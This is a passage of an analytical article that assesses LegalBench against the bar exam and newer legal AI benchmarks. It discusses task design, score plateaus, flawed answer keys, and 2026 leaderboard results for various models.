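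Some of this variation should cancel out in an average over 118 interpretation tasks, but much less will over five rule-recall tasks. GPT-4's 1.5-point lead over Claude-1 on rule-recall is therefore weak evidence that it knew more law, while its lead of about 25 points on issue-spotting is too large to explain by a lucky choice of examples. Scores from different studies need even more care because, according to Hazy Research's *Task organization*, users can redraw the split between examples and test cases. Two published LegalBench scores may therefore come from different prompts and even different questions.

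## Whether LegalBench is a better measure than an exam

LegalBench is better than the bar exam at showing which legal skills a model lacks, but the exam is better at showing whether a model can combine those skills in a full answer. Readers can also compare a model's exam score with those of human candidates. LegalBench has no scores from lawyers, so readers can't tell whether a competent junior lawyer would have done better than a model that scores 88%.

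### The case against earlier tests

One of Guha and colleagues' two objections to earlier tests was that most legal benchmarks rely on fine-tuning. This applies to LexGLUE but not to the bar-exam paper. Even for LexGLUE, it concerns how researchers ran the test more than the questions themselves. Chalkidis later gave ChatGPT the same questions as prompts, and LexGLUE and LegalBench both include a task on unfair terms of service.

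The other objection is that professional exams are "not always representative" of how people use models in law. Guha and colleagues say this in passing, without a citation, but it is clearly true of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, since clients don't give lawyers four answers to choose from. The objection is much weaker for the performance tests, which are closer to a junior lawyer's job than almost anything in LegalBench.

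LegalBench's separate scores are a stronger argument in its favour. On the forum posts, for example, GPT-4 scored over 95% at recognising questions about immigration, traffic and estates, but only 70.6% on torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). A legal aid office that wanted a model to sort enquiries could use those scores, but a bar-exam total of 297 wouldn't help it much. Katz's team did report multiple-choice scores by subject, but those don't show whether a model forgot the rule or misapplied it.

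Guha and colleagues also stress that lawyers took a leading role in designing the tasks. This gives LegalBench an advantage over benchmarks that computer scientists assembled from available labelled text, but not over the bar exam, which lawyers also write.

### What LegalBench leaves out

Almost three-quarters of LegalBench's tasks test interpretation, mostly of contracts and merger agreements. Only one task concerns the law of evidence. In 155 of the 162 tasks, the model picks from a fixed set of answers, usually two. Half of the bar exam's points come from writing, so in this respect LegalBench is further from legal practice than the exam is.

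The issue-spotting scores depend heavily on one legal advice forum, which supplies the posts for 16 of the 17 tasks. GPT-3.5 beat Claude-1 on 12 of those 16, but Claude-1 did better on the remaining task, which concerns lobbying. With more varied sources, Claude-1 might well have ranked above GPT-3.5.

The texts are also short, because most models could read only a few pages at a time when the project began. LegalBench's CUAD tasks, for example, are much easier than finding the same clauses in a full contract. The benchmark also covers mostly American law and leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree.

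Most importantly, LegalBench doesn't test connected answers. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that each step in a law exam builds on the one before, while each of their tasks tests a single step. In the BusinessMart lawsuit, a lawyer who doesn't think to ask where the company has its principal place of business won't reach the right rule. A LegalBench task would supply that question, and often the rule too. Small error rates also add up over several steps. If a model got each of four steps right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

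### Adoption and criticism

A copy of LegalBench's project notes on Ecosyste.ms lists two prominent users: Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes the results, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023), a broad comparison of general-purpose models that also includes medical questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reprints Vals AI's LegalBench scores and describes the benchmark as testing "tasks that mirror real legal work". The report praises LegalBench's realism but doesn't compare it with the bar exam. The claim that LegalBench is more realistic than an exam comes from its own authors.

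*LegalBench.PT* (2025), a test of Portuguese law, borrows LegalBench's name but uses exam-style questions, and likens its approach to exam-based studies such as Katz's. It acknowledges that this approach gives up LegalBench's separate measures of everyday legal tasks.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who led LegalBench. In *There is no free benchmark* (2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues, including Julian Nyarko and Daniel Ho from the LegalBench team, write that many public legal benchmarks reuse old datasets in ways that don't closely match real legal work, and that others focus narrowly on testing reasoning in isolation. Both descriptions fit LegalBench, though the text of that passage doesn't name it. Guha and colleagues add that no public benchmark covers large areas of practice such as drafting briefs, marking up contracts or answering research questions.

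They also show how a company can exploit an easy test. Paxton AI, a legal technology firm, advertised an accuracy above 94% on a dataset about whether one case explicitly overruled another. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out that programs that only look at which words appear are almost perfect on it. LegalBench has a task of the same kind. (Their paper also discloses that Guha once consulted for Casetext.)

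Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, object to the claim that such tests show how models could help people who can't afford a lawyer. Experts have usually tidied the facts in a benchmark question, while people representing themselves leave things out, make the important fact hard to find and misunderstand the law. Benchmark scores are therefore an upper bound on how well a model would serve them. The criticism is fair for most of LegalBench, but less so for the forum posts, which ordinary people wrote.

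### Scores in October 2026

Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard of 13 October 2026, still the current version in early December, covers 151 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (88.51%) and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (88.30%). GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, is 86th with 80.46%, and GPT-3.5 is 138th with 64.37%. Vals AI ran its own tests and combined the results into one average, so these figures are not comparable with the 2023 table. A single average, like an exam total, does not show where a model is weak, but Vals AI also publishes a chart of results by question type.

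The top ten models are within 1.6 points of each other. The gap of 0.05 points between the top two is too small to show which is better, because even if Vals AI used all of LegalBench's roughly 91,000 cases, each score would have a standard error of about 0.1 points, and more if small tasks count as much as large ones.

Top LegalBench scores have nearly stopped rising. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 87.03%, and almost a year of new models has added only 1.5 points. Stanford HAI noted that the top 15 models in early 2026 were within about 4 points of each other, which made them hard to distinguish. By October, the gap among the top 15 had narrowed to 2.3 points. LegalBench therefore seems to have a practical ceiling at around 90%.

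Wrong or debatable answer keys could explain a ceiling below 100%. Vals AI gives an example from the rule-recall tasks, a question that asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model answered Rule 5, which covers serving later documents, and got no credit. Vals AI says the question is tricky because both rules deal with notice, and a lawyer could reasonably ask which kind of notice the question refers to.

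There is no reliable figure for how common such problems are in LegalBench, but other tests have plenty. A practising lawyer checked 33 questions from *LegalBench.PT* and found that four had incorrect answers. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) blames poor labels in many legal tests on a failure to involve legal experts properly, which is less of a worry for LegalBench. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in a popular set of maths problems are invalid. Correcting the set moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. A 5% error rate in LegalBench would be three times the gap between the scores of its first and tenth models.

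Truong and colleagues also propose a way to find bad questions. They assume that the chance of model i answering question j correctly is

σ(θᵢ − zⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If this is right, models with higher total scores should tend to do better on every question. When stronger models do worse on a question, an expert should check it. In nine benchmarks, experts found flaws in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. The formula assumes that all the questions measure one ability, which is the assumption LegalBench's designers rejected, so it would be safer to apply the method to each task separately.

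Debatable labels and hard questions are more likely than contamination to explain why LegalBench scores level off. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that some tasks might have leaked into commercial models' training data, and the questions have been public ever since. This may have raised scores and brought weaker models closer to the leaders. But a model that had memorised the answer key would score close to 100%, because it would repeat the key's mistakes. Lawyers could check whether the labels are debatable by reviewing the questions that all the leading models get "wrong".

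### Newer tests

Newer legal tests use longer documents and ask for more complete work. One is CaseLaw v2, which asks questions about recent US and Canadian court decisions. Most of the decisions are too new to be in the models' training data, and licensing restrictions make them hard to collect in bulk. In the results Stanford HAI published, GPT-5.1 led with 73.4% and GPT-4.1 followed with 69.9%. GPT-4.1 was not in LegalBench's top 15 at the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led LegalBench, was not in the top two on CaseLaw v2.

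Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests agents, which are models that can use tools such as web and case-law search over many steps. Practising lawyers wrote the questions. In one, a Virginia freight company leases refrigerated trailers from a finance firm. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the freight company wants to know whether it can stop paying. The agent has to work out which part of the Uniform Commercial Code applies, find the Virginia version and explain the consequences. In LegalBench's task on the same code, a model only has to say whether the code or the common law governs a contract.

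Another model grades each answer against a list of required points, nine on average, and the answer passes only if it covers them all. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 55.29%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 49.52% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.08%. With partial credit, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.58%. Every model did worse on questions that required it to reconcile conflicting or overlapping legal authorities. An earlier Vals AI study, which did include lawyers, found a similar weakness. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the AI tools were more accurate overall, but the lawyers did better at complex reasoning across several jurisdictions.

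Some models rank very differently on the research test than on LegalBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is fifth on LegalBench with 87.40%, nearly four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Gemini in all eight areas of law. In civil litigation, for example, it scored 52% and Gemini scored 11%. Part of this gap may reflect skill at searching, but a lawyer choosing a research assistant needs one that can search well.

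Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, goes further and tests whole assignments. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, group LegalBench with tests of "short-horizon reasoning", such as reading a contract and answering a question. Their benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas. In one, a partner asks for a memo on a $458 million takeover, and the agent must search the target company's files for contracts that a change of ownership would affect. It must find nine planted issues and satisfy 57 criteria. Like the bar exam's performance tests, the tasks combine a short instruction, a closed set of documents and a written product, but they are much larger.

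A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the missing risk could change the deal. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* gives results for 120 unpublished tasks as of 19 November 2026. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest completion rate, 27.08%, although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. The public tasks average about 60 criteria each. If the model's failures were spread evenly at random, it would complete only about one task in ten (0.963⁶⁰), so its mistakes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

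Eleven models appear under the same name on this leaderboard and on Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard:

| Model | LegalBench (%) | Harvey's tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30 | 27.08 |
| Wonder Full | 87.42 | 23.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99 | 12.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21 | 12.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84 | 14.58 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39 | 18.33 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 83.93 | 10.42 |
| Hy4 Preview | 83.76 | 8.75 |
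| Inkling Small | 82.99 | 2.92 |
| Inkling | 82.95 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 82.36 | 10.83 |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings. LegalBench is therefore still some guide to which models do better at long assignments, but a poor guide to how much better. Gemini 4 Argon is only 5.3 points ahead of Inkling Small on LegalBench, but completes nine times as many of Harvey's tasks. The eleven models compared also exclude LegalBench's top two, whose successor, Claude Fable 5.2, completed just 5% of Harvey's tasks.

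Rankings on Harvey's test depend on the scoring rules as well. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented or false statement, even if it meets every criterion. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads that version with 20.8%. In Vals AI's results, Meta's Wonder Full is 7 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis puts Wonder Full about 2 points behind, probably because it found 0.62 serious false statements per task in that model's work and 0.06 in GPT-6.2 Astra's.
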